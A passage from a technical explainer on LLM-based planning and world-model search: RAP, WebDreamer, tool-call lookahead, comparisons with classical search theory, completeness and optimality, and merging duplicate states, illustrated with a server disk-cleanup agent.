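The search explores compression next, even though it has the lowest value, because one visit is too few to estimate that value reliably. With $w = 0.2$, the bonuses would shrink and the search would go back to moving the backups, at 0.84.

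**Expansion.** The proposer suggests several actions from the selected state, and the predictor describes the result of each. After the archives have been compressed, for example, the proposer might suggest checking the scheduled jobs. The predictor then describes the resulting state as "220 GB free. The nightly report job reads the archives directly and fails on compressed files."

**Simulation.** The controller continues from one of the new states until it reaches the goal, a dead end or a depth limit. At each step it generates a few actions and takes the one with the best immediate reward. In this phase, RAP leaves out rewards that are slow to compute, such as agreement, which needs repeated samples. On the server, the simulated agent might restore the archives to fix the report job, which leads to the state "40 GB free. All jobs are running." This state is no closer to the goal than the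 starting state, so suppose the path earns only 0.1.

**Back-propagation.** The controller passes the result back up the path and updates $Q$ for every action on it. If it averages over visits, the value of compression falls from 0.5 to 0.3. After nine visits, the totals are 1.46 for deleting the logs, 1.44 for moving the backups and 1.35 for compression, so the next iteration starts with deleting the logs.

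For mathematics, Hao and colleagues set $Q$ to the highest average reward along any future path found so far, instead of averaging across paths. That rule would leave compression at 0.5, because the bad outcome doesn't count when a better one has been found. This makes sense if the agent can choose which future to follow, but if the better future exists only because of a mistaken prediction, the mistake stays in the plan.

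The same problem affects the choice of the final plan. The controller can follow the highest $Q$ at each level, take the most visited path, or return the path from the best iteration. Hao and colleagues often got the best results by returning the path from the best iteration. In Blocksworld that iteration is usually one in which every goal condition holds, but on the server it may be the one whose outcome the predictor overestimated most, so the most visited path is probably a safer choice there.

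All of this happens before the agent touches any files, but it takes many model calls. With four actions per step, a depth of six and 20 iterations, a search could need up to 480 predictions.

### How RAP did on Blocksworld

Hao and colleagues used LLaMA-33B, an open model from early 2023, on 201 problems with up to five blocks. They grouped the problems by the length of the shortest solution.

| Method | 2 steps (30 problems) | 4 steps (57) | 6 steps (114) |
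|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP solved 64% of the problems overall with 20 iterations, while GPT-4 solved 48%. The claim that a much smaller model beat GPT-4 by 33% refers to this relative gain. Nearly all the lead came from the shorter problems. On the six-step problems, a 20-iteration search with LLaMA-33B did about as well as one attempt by GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

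Hao and colleagues gave three reasons for the improvement. Keeping track of the state prevents illegal moves, the search can back up after a bad start, and the controller can present each predicted state as a new, shorter problem that leaves out the steps that led to it.

Hao and colleagues generated the list of valid actions from the domain's rules and the current arrangement of blocks. The language model predicted the results and ranked the options, but it didn't have to work out which moves were legal. The comparison methods had no such list and could fail by writing an impossible move. Nobody can write a complete list of legal and sensible actions for a shared server, so an agent there would have to rely on the model to identify them as well.

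A further test used Llama-2 70B on the full set of 602 problems, minus those used as examples. RAP solved 65% when the worked examples had the same solution length as the problem, which requires knowing that length in advance, and 51% when the examples were random. Generating a single plan solved 8% and 5%, respectively. On 12-step problems, RAP's success rates fell to 32% and 9%.

Hao and colleagues also tested the rewards separately. In Blocksworld, likelihood and the heuristic together solved 88% of cases. Alone, likelihood solved 46%, the heuristic 21%, and self-evaluation 14%. With no reward, the search solved 2%. Adding self-evaluation to likelihood and the heuristic raised the result only to 91%. Most of the guidance therefore came from the probabilities the model assigned to actions and from a program's comparison with the goal, rather than from the model's evaluation of its own steps.

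This didn't carry over to mathematics. On 300 problems from GSM8K, agreement alone gave 49.0%, adding self-evaluation raised this to 50.3%, and adding likelihood lowered it to 44.3%. A builder should therefore test the rewards on their own task instead of copying a published mixture. The whole method also helped less in mathematics. RAP scored 51.6% on the full test, compared with 46.8% for the most common answer among ten chains of thought.

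### Predicting web pages

A Blocksworld agent can try anything in its head because the rules are few and fixed. On the web, an agent can't know what is behind a link until it clicks, and some clicks place an order or change a privacy setting. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent called WebDreamer that predicts the result of each click before making one. For each real action, it goes through the following steps:

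1. The proposer samples several actions for the current page, and a further call removes the irrelevant ones.
2. The predictor describes in a few sentences what each remaining action would change.
3. The evaluator rates each predicted result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the controller averages several predictions and ratings.
4. The agent carries out the action with the best average, looks at the real page and starts again.

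In one example, an agent shopping for a disk could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. GPT-4o predicted what each action would show, and "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8. After the click, the agent discards the prediction and works from the page that actually loaded, so an error in one prediction doesn't become the starting point for the next real decision. Engineers call this method model predictive control and have long used it to run industrial processes.

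Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that chose actions without predicting their results. On one benchmark they could also compare it with an agent that searched by actually clicking and backing up. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100) | Mind2Web-Live (104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
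| Search by real clicks | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicting | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicting | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-72B predicting | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicting | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

With GPT-4o as the predictor, the agent did better on all three benchmarks. The gains are useful but are based on modest numbers of tasks. The agent completed 55 tasks instead of 41 on VisualWebArena, and 26 instead of 21 on Mind2Web-Live. On the third benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, an automatic judge that agreed with people 85% of the time graded the results.

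The agent's performance depended heavily on which model made the predictions. With the small general model Qwen2-VL-7B, the agent did slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks than it did with no predictions. Gu and colleagues trained that model on 3.1 million examples of web actions and their results, and the trained version, Dreamer-7B, recovered most of GPT-4o's advantage.

One WebDreamer experiment tested whether the predictions themselves helped, or whether the agent would gain as much from a second look at its options. In this version, the evaluator scored the actions directly, without predictions. On the shopping tasks, it did only a little better than an agent with neither predictions nor a second look, and clearly worse than full WebDreamer. This is good evidence that writing down the predicted consequences improved the agent's choices.

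WebDreamer took 179 to 234 seconds per task, compared with 68 to 88 for the agent without predictions and 749 to 972 for the search that used real clicks. It needed hardly any extra real actions, which matters most on sites where actions are hard to undo.

### Predicting tool calls

Many agents now work mainly through tools, such as database queries, weather services and server commands. Each call can cost money or fail, so predicting its result first is useful here too. The systems of 2026 use such predictions in quite different ways.

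Wu, Guo and Li (2026), in *Lookahead-R*, used predictions to pick a tool from a collection of 47,000. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B to write out the response it expected from a tool, along with estimates of the tool's usefulness, risk of failure and delay. In their example, a user uploads a film poster and asks who directed the film. A tool that looks up directors by film title seems relevant, but the model predicts an error because the request doesn't include the title as text. It predicts success for a tool that accepts images.

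A Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates. The value of a tool is its average predicted usefulness minus a multiple of its average predicted risk, $Q = \bar{V} - \lambda\bar{R}$. The selection rule also subtracts a penalty for delay. This is close to the rule Herd sketched, which subtracted estimated risk from expected reward.

In a test on 1,000 single-tool requests, the full system succeeded 78.5% of the time. When Wu and colleagues had the search assume that every call would work, success fell to 61.5% and the share of failed calls rose from 4.1% to 28.3%. The tree search was otherwise the same, so the difference came from predicting failures. Because each request needed only one tool, the test provides little evidence about the value of planning several steps ahead.

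The results against other systems are less impressive than the paper's summary suggests, which claims a better balance of accuracy and speed in all test scenarios. Agents using Lookahead-R completed 77.4% of tasks, compared with 75.8% for ToolGen, the best earlier system. Lookahead-R came first on only three of the nine measures of how well each system ranked the right tools.

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested predictions on 24 longer tasks, each requiring tools from two or three separate services. The baseline was ReAct, a plain agent loop without predictions. The alternatives planned the whole task on simulated tool responses before making any real calls. One version simulated a single plan, and the other used Monte Carlo tree search. Both were run with three different predictors, so the table gives their scores as ranges. All scores are out of 100.

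| Agent | Overall, gpt-oss-120b planning | Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 planning | Task fulfilment, gpt-oss-120b | Task fulfilment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no predictions | 36.1 | 56.6 | 46.8 | 66.6 |
| One simulated plan | 36.4–42.4 | 49.3–52.1 | 31.4–38.5 | 41.6–48.2 |
| Tree search | 30.1–44.8 | 36.0–38.7 | 31.6–34.5 | 46.1–51.0 |

With the weaker planner, gpt-oss-120b, five of the six predictive set-ups had a better overall score than ReAct. But the overall score also covers how neatly an agent chooses and orders its tools, and ReAct scored higher in every comparison on whether the agent did what the user asked. With the stronger planner, ReAct had the best overall score too.

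Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that these measures undervalue efficiency, and propose a revised score that rewards successful calls and a low number of calls. Most of the predictive agents beat ReAct on this score. ReAct was wasteful, making almost 30 calls per task with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the set-up with the best efficiency score averaged only 1.1 to 1.5 calls on tasks that needed at least two services, so its low number of calls may partly reflect stopping before the work was done.

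The number of tasks may also differ. The total and average token counts imply that five of the six one-plan set-ups have token data for only 8 to 11 tasks, so small differences in the table mean little.

The timing of the predictions probably explains much of the poor result. WebDreamer checks the real page after every action, but the agents in *MCP-Cosmos* carried out their finished plans without revising them, because revision was too expensive for the benchmark. If the server agent plans to look up the ID of the backup job and then change that job's folder, a predictor can predict that the lookup will return an ID but not which one, so a plan that contains a guessed ID will fail.

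*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit. Its predictor may get a stock price wrong, but it predicts the format and structure of a tool's output well enough to estimate which calls the rest of a task will need. The system uses this estimate to keep an agent within its budget. It simulates one path rather than searching a tree, because tools accept free text, which makes the number of possible actions unlimited, and because the agents are too slow for repeated branching.

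### One step ahead or a deep tree

If the proposer suggests four actions in every state, looking one step ahead takes 4 predictions, and searching a full tree three steps deep takes 84. On the web, the extra predictions haven't improved decisions. Gu and colleagues tried horizons of one, two and three steps with GPT-4o. All three beat the agent without predictions, but one step worked best.

Both the proposer and the predictor contributed to the problem. When continuing from an imagined page, the model tended to propose actions that would help with the task even if nothing on that page made them possible. For example, a predicted page might show only a list of categories, and the next imagined action would be to click "Add to basket". After two or three such steps, every branch seemed to be heading for success, and the evaluator could no longer distinguish between them. This fault is separate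 from the measured growth of prediction errors with depth, and it can ruin a deep search even when each prediction is reasonable.

Blocksworld avoided it because the legal moves came from the domain's rules. That may be the main reason a deep tree worked there with a model far weaker than GPT-4o. Outside information can also help on less tidy tasks. Li and colleagues' system, R-WoM, retrieves tutorials before it predicts, and its predictions for desktop software stay useful for up to three steps.

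*MCP-Cosmos* found mixed results when it compared tree search with a single simulated plan. When gpt-oss-120b did the planning, tree search scored higher with two of the three predictors, though once by only 0.4 points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the planning, tree search scored 12 to 13 points lower with all three. A deeper or wider search gives the controller more chances to find a good plan, but also to find one that only looks good because of a mistake.

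One-step lookahead can miss later consequences. On the server, compressing the archives seems fine one step ahead, with 220 GB free, and the broken report job appears only when the search looks further. A one-step planner therefore depends on the evaluator to detect from the predicted state alone that trouble may follow. One step is enough for clicks, because the agent can usually go back after a wrong one. It may not be able to undo a deletion, so a builder could reasonably keep one step as the default and simulate further before irreversible actions.

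Knowing better how the environment works may help more than searching deeper. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, three grid games without telling it the rules. After every few games, the model revised a written rulebook based on what had happened, and used it to predict the result of each possible move one step ahead. Its success rate reached 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, a navigation game. An untrained version given the correct rules succeeded 26% of the time in Minesweeper.

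Wang and colleagues also trained the model on the results of its games, so we can't tell from the comparison with the untrained version how much the lookahead contributed. A version that never wrote down any rules hardly improved, which suggests the rulebook mattered. The rulebook also lets a person read the rules behind a prediction and correct any false ones.

In most of these systems, a program decides when to make a prediction and how to use it. Leaving these decisions to the model works less well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that can process images an optional simulator. For the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Outside the GPT-5 family, most models did worse on average with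 access to the simulator than without it.

Requiring the models to simulate before acting didn't reliably help either. Qian and colleagues found that the models asked for unhelpful simulations, misread the results or failed to act on them. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use such a tool better. Until tests show that they do, a builder should have the search controller request the predictions and compare the scores, as RAP and WebDreamer do.

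## How this differs from classical search

Herd claimed that a loose search has no well-defined state space apart from the algorithm that explores it. Most classical programs, like a language model, create states only when they need them, so that alone does not distinguish the two. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, put the size of the space for chess at perhaps $10^{120}$. No computer could store that many positions, so a chess program works out each one from the rules when it gets there.

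Chess is still classical because the rules determine the result of every move, so a program gets the same position whether it considers a knight move first or last. The classical successor function $\mathcal{O}(s)$ depends only on the state $s$. For a loose search, the function is more accurately written $\mathcal{O}(s, q, \omega)$, where $q$ is the rest of the prompt and $\omega$ stands for the random draws. For example, if the server agent's prompt mentions that one team recently complained about missing logs, the predictor may add a complaint to the predicted result of deleting logs, although nothing about the server has changed.

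### What exactly is undefined

Herd's claim is false if the states are simply texts. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, define language as the set of all sequences of up to $L$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \bigcup_{n=1}^{L} V^n$$

This set is finite, and searching doesn't change it. Moves within it are also well defined when each action only appends a thought. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) points out that such an action leads to exactly one next state, so the only randomness is in which actions the model proposes. But such a space is too permissive to be useful for planning. It contains a text in which Dunmore has a bridge and another in which it doesn't, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

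The claim is more convincing if a state is supposed to be a situation. On the map, "Colby" refers to one town, and the town determines which roads lead out of it. The statement "160 GB free, the old logs are gone and all services are running" fits many different servers. Restarting a service would free more space on the servers where it still has a deleted file open, but would free nothing on the others. The same text and action can therefore lead to different results, because the text omits something the result depends on. Formal planning languages such as STRIPS avoid this by treating any fact not listed in the state as false. Ordinary prose has no such convention, so the predictor has to fill the gaps, and it may fill them differently each time.

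The claim is most clearly right about the space that a particular run explores. A node's successors depend on the samples, the wording of the prompt and, when the proposer generates a list, the candidates already on it. If the evaluator votes, a node's score also depends on which other nodes are in the same prompt.

An engineer could remove the randomness by using greedy decoding with a fixed prompt and a fixed version of the model. Apart from small numerical differences between computers, each text would then have one set of successors, and the search would formally count as classical. Runs would be easier to repeat, but the predictions could still be wrong. If the predictor always gives 160 GB when a service has the log open, the successor function is well defined, but its output is incorrect. Randomness is therefore a smaller difference from classical search than the fact that nothing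 outside the model determines what an action leads to during the search.

### Sharon's formal version

Sharon defines a state as a sequence of thoughts, $s = [z_0, z_1, \dots, z_t]$. The first element, $z_0$, is the prompt that describes the problem, the starting situation and the goal. The successor function adds one thought, so each successor has the form $s + [z_{t+1}]$.

His worked example is a Blocksworld problem in which block A sits on B, B sits on C, and the goal is to have C on B. After the thoughts "put A on the table" and "put B on A", the proposer suggests three next moves:

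- Putting A on C is illegal because B is on top of A, so a validator removes it.
- Putting C on B achieves the goal. The plan has three moves and the model estimates that none remain, so $f = 3 + 0 = 3$.
- Putting B back on the table leaves about one more move, so $f = 3 + 1 = 4$.

The controller picks the second candidate, and an outside simulator confirms that it works. No node describes how the blocks are arranged, so finding the arrangement requires replaying the moves from the start.

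Sharon therefore separates the problem graph from the thought tree. The problem graph's vertices are arrangements of blocks, and its edges are moves. With three blocks there are only 13 arrangements. The vertices of the thought tree are sequences of thoughts, and their number is unlimited because a planner can move a block back and forth forever. Putting B back on the table leaves all three blocks on the table, an arrangement the planner could have reached in two moves instead of three. The thought tree would hold the two-move and three-move routes as separate nodes at different depths.

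In classical search, the length of a solution and the number of legal moves are properties of the problem graph. Sharon argues that when a problem has no formal specification, the number of thoughts only measures how the designer chose to divide up the text. We therefore can't infer much about the difficulty of a web task or a server repair from a claim that a planner "searches ten steps ahead".

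The thought tree also grows differently from a classical search tree. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible thoughts of 20 tokens, so the controller can only sample a few. Classical programs sometimes generate only some of a state's successors, but they choose which ones to postpone and can come back for the rest. A language model leaves out successors by chance, and expanding the same state again gives a different selection. Sharon calls this stochastic partial expansion.

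His scheme best fits search over partial solutions. A predictive search can use it by treating each predicted state as another thought in the sequence, but the sequence then contains both decisions and guesses about their results. Carrying out the same decisions in the real world may not lead to the predicted situation.

### A new algorithm or a new domain

Sharon regards tree-of-thought planning as heuristic search in a fundamentally new domain, whereas Herd contrasted his own loose search with existing search algorithms. Sharon's paper appeared in August 2026 in the proceedings of a symposium on combinatorial search, and in it he asks researchers in that field to study the subject.

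Herd's contrast doesn't hold for the search controller. Yao and colleagues' Tree of Thoughts uses beam search and depth-first search, both decades old. Liu and colleagues likewise describe Tree of Thoughts as classical search with model calls in place of the usual functions for generating and evaluating nodes. They interpret ordinary chain of thought as greedy search guided by a heuristic hidden inside the model. They also consider the objection that language models call for entirely new designs, and reply that any such shift hasn't yet appeared in today's agents.

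Sharon accepts most of Herd's points. He lists random successors, states made of language and scores without guarantees as new challenges for the theory. They disagree mainly about what the text represents. In Sharon's examples, someone could write down the problem graph, and a sequence of thoughts corresponds indirectly to one of its vertices. Herd was thinking of a general agent that faces situations nobody has specified. The shared server also has a problem graph, made up of its real configurations and the commands that connect them, but the planner can only look something up in that graph by running a command.

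For a builder, this means that the controller can come straight out of a textbook, while the proofs in the textbook may not apply.

### Older theories of problem spaces

Simon and Newell drew a similar distinction in their summary of the theory of human problem solving as it stood in 1970. The task environment is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, and the problem space is how a particular person represents it to work on it. Each node in a problem space is a state of knowledge. In one of their puzzles, the solver replaces letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. After one step, the puzzle is the same, but the solver now knows that T is 0 and that 1 carries into the next column.

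A state statement is a state of knowledge in this sense, except that some of the "knowledge" may be false. Choosing what to write in it can also matter as much as the search. Simon and Newell's example is minimising the number of matches in a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players. Searching all possible pairings is infeasible, but every match eliminates one player and 108 players have to lose, so any arrangement takes 108 matches. Similarly, a server planner whose state statements list open files can avoid a mistake that no amount of search would reveal if the statements listed only free space.

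Simon and Newell held that the structure of the task environment determines which problem spaces are possible. This was a reasonable claim for their subjects, who worked on chess, logic and number puzzles with fixed rules. It is less safe for a language model, which can easily produce a problem space that includes a bridge at Dunmore when no such bridge exists. Simon and Newell also admitted that they had only fragmentary answers about how people construct a problem space. In a loose search, the model has to construct the problem space while it searches.

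Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, went further and argued that hardly any real problem is well structured until someone has prepared it for a solver. He listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The map has all of them, while the server fails most:

| Characteristic | Route to Garth | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| A definite, mechanical test for a solution | Is the driver in Garth? | A program can test for 200 GB free, but not fully for "no team loses work" |
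| A space that can represent every state the solver might consider | Six towns | Nobody can list every fact that might matter |
| Representable moves | Roads | Commands and requests in free text |
| A place for any knowledge the solver might acquire | Distances | The agent may discover a new kind of dependency partway through |
| Completely accurate effects of actions | Yes, if the map is right | No, as the open log file shows |
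| All of this with a practicable amount of computation | Yes | No |

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly clear subproblem, such as heating, but the work brings to mind new requirements and options that change the problem space. Simon described the problem as well structured in the small but ill structured in the large. He thought an ordinary problem solver, alternating with a memory that keeps adding relevant information, could handle this without any new kind of mechanism.

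This supports Sharon's side of the argument. Simon's account of a robot in the real world also nearly describes modern agents. The robot's internal picture leaves out most details and predicts the effects of actions inexactly, so the robot revises the picture after each action and plans again, as WebDreamer does.

But a language model differs from the memory in Simon's design, where the architect's memory and reference books supply stored information and separate processes work on it. A loose search may use one model to recall a fact, invent a missing one and judge whether the result looks promising. Simon also noted that the conclusions of a well-known program of his day were reliable because it had complete and accurate information about a toy world of blocks. He excluded the program from his definition of a robot for that reason, and results from Blocksworld today call for the same caution.

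### Soundness and completeness

A sound planner never returns a plan that fails, so its successor function and goal test must be correct for the real problem. In a predictive search, the language model supplies both and can get either wrong, so a plan can pass every test inside the search and still fail when executed.

Soundness is the easiest guarantee to recover because it only requires checking the finished plan. In Sharon's Blocksworld example, a simulator carries out the moves before the planner returns them, so invalid plans are rejected however bad the model's proposals are. RAP's goal check doesn't provide this protection, since it tests a state that the model itself predicted. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes systems in which a language model helps break up large problems for a classical planner. Its proof that the resulting plans are valid relies on the system never directly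 executing a plan the model wrote. All such proofs show only that a plan is valid according to the simulator or formal description, so they don't help if that description leaves out the open log file.

A complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. For this, expanding a state must eventually produce every successor that a solution might need, and the search must not permanently discard any of them.

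Random sampling breaks the first condition. Suppose the action the planner needs has a probability of 0.1 each time the proposer samples. The chance that it is missing from five independent samples is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. If the plan needs three such actions in a row, all three appear in only $(1 - 0.59)^3$, or about 7%, of runs. More samples help, but a full tree grows quickly:

| Samples per state | Chance of one needed action | Chance of all three | Nodes in a full tree three levels deep |
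|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 7% | 155 |
| 10 | 65% | 28% | 1,110 |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 8,420 |
| 39 | 98% | 95% | 60,879 |

These figures are for independent samples and a search that prunes nothing. A better evaluator would not change them, because it can only score proposed actions. More iterations of Monte Carlo tree search won't add a missing action either if the controller fixes a node's children when it first opens the node.

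The controller can instead keep returning to every state for new samples. As long as each needed action has some minimum probability, the chance of missing the plan falls towards zero. Levin tree search, which Sharon discusses, makes the amount of search needed more predictable. It opens nodes in order of $d(n)/\pi(n)$, where $d(n)$ is the node's depth and $\pi(n)$ is the product of the probabilities of the actions leading to it. It opens at most roughly $d(n)/\pi(n)$ nodes before finding a solution at node $n$. For three actions with a probability of 0.1 each, the limit is about $3/0.001 = 3{,}000$. The algorithm needs access to the probabilities and to the unlikely actions, which many commercial models don't provide.

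If the model gives the needed action a probability of practically zero, no amount of sampling will help. The action must then come from another source, such as the list of legal moves that Hao and colleagues took from the rules of Blocksworld.

Pruning breaks the second condition. *On the Roles of LLMs in Planning* (2024) describes a classical planner in which a language model suggests which actions to remove. To stay complete, the planner removes each suggested action only with some probability, so an action the model wrongly rejects may still be kept. This added some search steps, but the total was still far below the planner's total without the model.

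Completeness may be worth giving up in many applications. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) tested model-written programs on formal planning problems and found that soundness was important for performance, while completeness wasn't always necessary. Giving up completeness makes sense when the agent can ask a person for help if it fails to find a plan. It is riskier when the planner reports that no safe option exists, because the proposer may have failed to generate one.

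### Optimality and convergence

An optimal planner returns the lowest-cost plan. A* is optimal if the search generates all the successors, the path costs are accurate, and the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost.

A single overestimate can make A* miss the shortest route. Colby is 6 km from Garth by road, but suppose a language model guesses 12 km, while the other estimates stay the same. Colby now scores 2 + 12 = 14. A* opens Dunmore at 9 and Barrow at 11, then reaches Garth through Barrow at 12. It returns this 12 km route without ever opening Colby, although the route through Colby is 8 km.

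Most evaluators estimate how likely a partial plan is to succeed rather than its remaining cost, so a high score is good, whereas a high remaining cost is bad. Sharon gives two ways to turn a success score $h$ into something like a cost, $-\log h$ and $1/h - 1$, and they can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan has taken one step and scores 0.4, and another has taken two steps and scores 0.9. If each step costs 1 and the search adds that cost to the converted score, $-\log h$ favors the first plan (1.92 against 2.11, with the natural logarithm), while $1/h - 1$ favors the second (2.11 against 2.50).

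| Plan so far | $g - \log h$ | $g + 1/h - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One step, success score 0.4 | 1.92 | 2.50 |
| Two steps, success score 0.9 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

A* opens the shorter plan first with the logarithm and the longer one first with the other formula. Neither converted number estimates how many steps remain, so the choice of formula decides the order of the search. The logarithm makes sense if the path cost is also a sum of negative log probabilities. However, the search then favours plans whose wording the model assigns high probability, which aren't necessarily those with the lowest action costs, and it also tends to favour short plans.

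None of the systems Sharon surveyed computes its heuristic from an explicit model of the domain. Two other recent methods, ToolChain\* and Q\*, run A\* on language-model states, but they use learned or estimated heuristics and so lose the guarantee of optimality that makes A\* attractive.

Sharon suggests combining the model's estimate with a formula known to be admissible, for instance by using the formula as a floor. A floor only raises estimates that are too low, so it won't prevent the mistake at Colby, where the estimate is too high. The planner also needs a ceiling. If it limits each estimate to 1.5 times the straight-line distance, any route A* returns will be at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. Colby's straight-line distance is 5 km, so its estimate falls from 12 to 7.5 and its total to 9.5. A* then opens it before Barrow and finds the 8 km route. This works because no road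 is shorter than the straight line between its ends, but few people could write a similar formula for "without any team losing work".

Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to converge, meaning that as the number of iterations grows, its estimated values settle and it increasingly favours the best action. The usual proofs require that the search keeps trying every action and that repeated estimates of the same quantity settle. Sharon warns that the estimates may not settle when a language model's outputs change over time. This could happen if a provider updates the model during a long run, or if the controller adds lessons from failed branches to the prompt. A builder can prevent both by keeping the model version and prompts fixed during a search.

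Even then, the values converge to what the model predicts. Suppose deleting the logs would really free enough space 40% of the time, but the model predicts success 90% of the time. After 10 simulations, the estimate is around 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.09. After 1,000, the standard error falls to about 0.009, but the estimate is still too high by about 0.5. To converge to the real value, the planner would need outcomes from the server itself or from an accurate simulator.

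### When two texts describe one state

Suppose the server agent compresses the archives and then moves the backups. One predictor call returns "470 GB free, with compressed archives and the backups on the second disk." If the agent reverses the order, another call may return "The data disk is nearly half empty. The archives open slowly and the backups now live elsewhere." The server ends up in the same state either way, but a program that compares the texts will store two nodes and search from both.

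The waste grows quickly. With five actions that don't affect each other, a tree of all possible orders has 326 nodes, counting the root, while the server has only 32 different states. Classical graph search avoids this waste by storing each state once. Sharon notes that it would also work for thought trees if the program could recover the state of the world from the thoughts, but he considers reliable detection of duplicates an open problem. The controller can't ignore order either, because deleting the logs before copying them leaves nothing to copy.

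Repeated proposals cause a simpler version of the problem. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a planner that generates the same question on two branches, once as how many pages Julie read yesterday and once as what number of pages Julie finished reading yesterday. The method groups such proposals by meaning so that the search explores the question only once. *EquivPruner* (2025) trains a small model to recognise mathematical steps that are equivalent despite different wording. Merging equivalent proposals could greatly reduce the computation needed to sample for completeness. If every state had ten equally likely actions, 39 samples would contain about ten different ones, and merging the repeats would cut the full tree from 60,879 nodes to about 1,110.

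Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, tested merging on school mathematics. Their method, FETCH, uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. After each expansion, a clustering algorithm groups the new nodes that are close together. The group takes the score of its best member, and when the search expands the group, it works through the original nodes in order of score. These are the results for merging with Monte Carlo tree search:

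| Test set | Accuracy without merging | Accuracy with merging | Tokens without merging | Tokens with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.8% | 84.5% | 10,700 | 3,030 |
| GSM-Plus | 67.6% | 67.0% | 14,100 | 3,430 |
| MATH | 37.4% | 38.0% | 59,000 | 20,300 |

The search used about a third of the tokens or fewer, with almost no change in accuracy. Beam search saved far fewer tokens because it always expands a fixed number of nodes.

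Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary embedding model was often insensitive to numbers. This is a serious fault in mathematics, and it would be just as serious when comparing a server state with 160 GB free to one with 60. They therefore trained the embedding model on pairs of steps. In one version, two steps count as the same if swapping them hardly changes the probability of what the language model writes next. On 200 pairs from GSM8K, this raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.46 to 0.88. On pairs from the harder MATH set, the correlation rose only from 0.41 to 0.66. The training is also limited for predictive search, because two states can lead the model to the same next step and still differ in a way that matters on the real server.

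*Chopping Trees* (2025) takes a harsher approach. It groups sibling nodes whose similarity is above a threshold, keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest. It was about 2.3 times as fast as the same search without merging. The paper claims that the method explores 85–90% fewer nodes, but its detailed figures show that it generates 85–90% fewer and explores 75–78% fewer. The paper also reports no systematic loss of accuracy, yet accuracy was 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points lower than that of the unmerged search in all eight comparisons.

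*Chopping Trees* acknowledges two kinds of merging error. The program may keep two descriptions of the same state because their wording differs, which wastes model calls. Or it may merge two different states because their descriptions are similar, which can remove the only branch that leads to a solution. A stricter threshold makes the second error less common but the first more common. A wrong merge does less harm in FETCH because the original nodes stay available inside the group.

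All four methods look for duplicates among the candidates from a single expansion. They would catch two wordings of "move the backups" but not the two orders of moving and compressing, which end up on different branches. Graph of Thoughts doesn't solve this either, since it merges different thoughts into a new one. A builder could have the predictor fill in fixed fields, such as free space, the location of the backups and the condition of the archives, and have a program compare these across the whole tree. The comparison would be exact for everything in the fields, but states that differ only in other respects would look identical.

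The threshold for grouping predictions should be strictest before an action the agent can't undo. "The backups are on the second disk" and "The backups are copying to the second disk" are worded similarly, so an embedding model may well group them, but deleting the originals is safe only in the first case.

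## How accurate the predictions are and how errors grow with depth

A builder can measure a predictor's accuracy by having the controller log each predicted state before the agent acts and the observed state afterwards, then comparing the two. If the controller requests the prediction after the agent acts, the prompt may already contain the outcome.

### Four scores for one prediction

Suppose the server agent deletes the old logs while a service still has 90 GB of them open. A single mark of "wrong" would say little about the prediction, so the builder scores it in four parts:

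| Question | Predicted | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the action possible? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| What changed? | Logs gone, 160 GB free | Logs gone, 70 GB free | Half right |
| What stayed the same? | Services running, backups untouched | Services running, backups untouched | Right |
| Would the error have altered the choice? | 40 GB still to find | 130 GB still to find | Probably, since moving the backups meets the target in one step |

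Changed and unchanged facts need separate scores because most of a state usually stays the same. If a state lists 50 facts and an action changes two, a predictor that copies the old state gets 96% of the facts right but is useless for planning. A predictor can also make the opposite mistake and invent changes. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a judge prompted to mark a prediction wrong if it adds events, such as when the agent only walked to a place but the prediction says something there was also opened.

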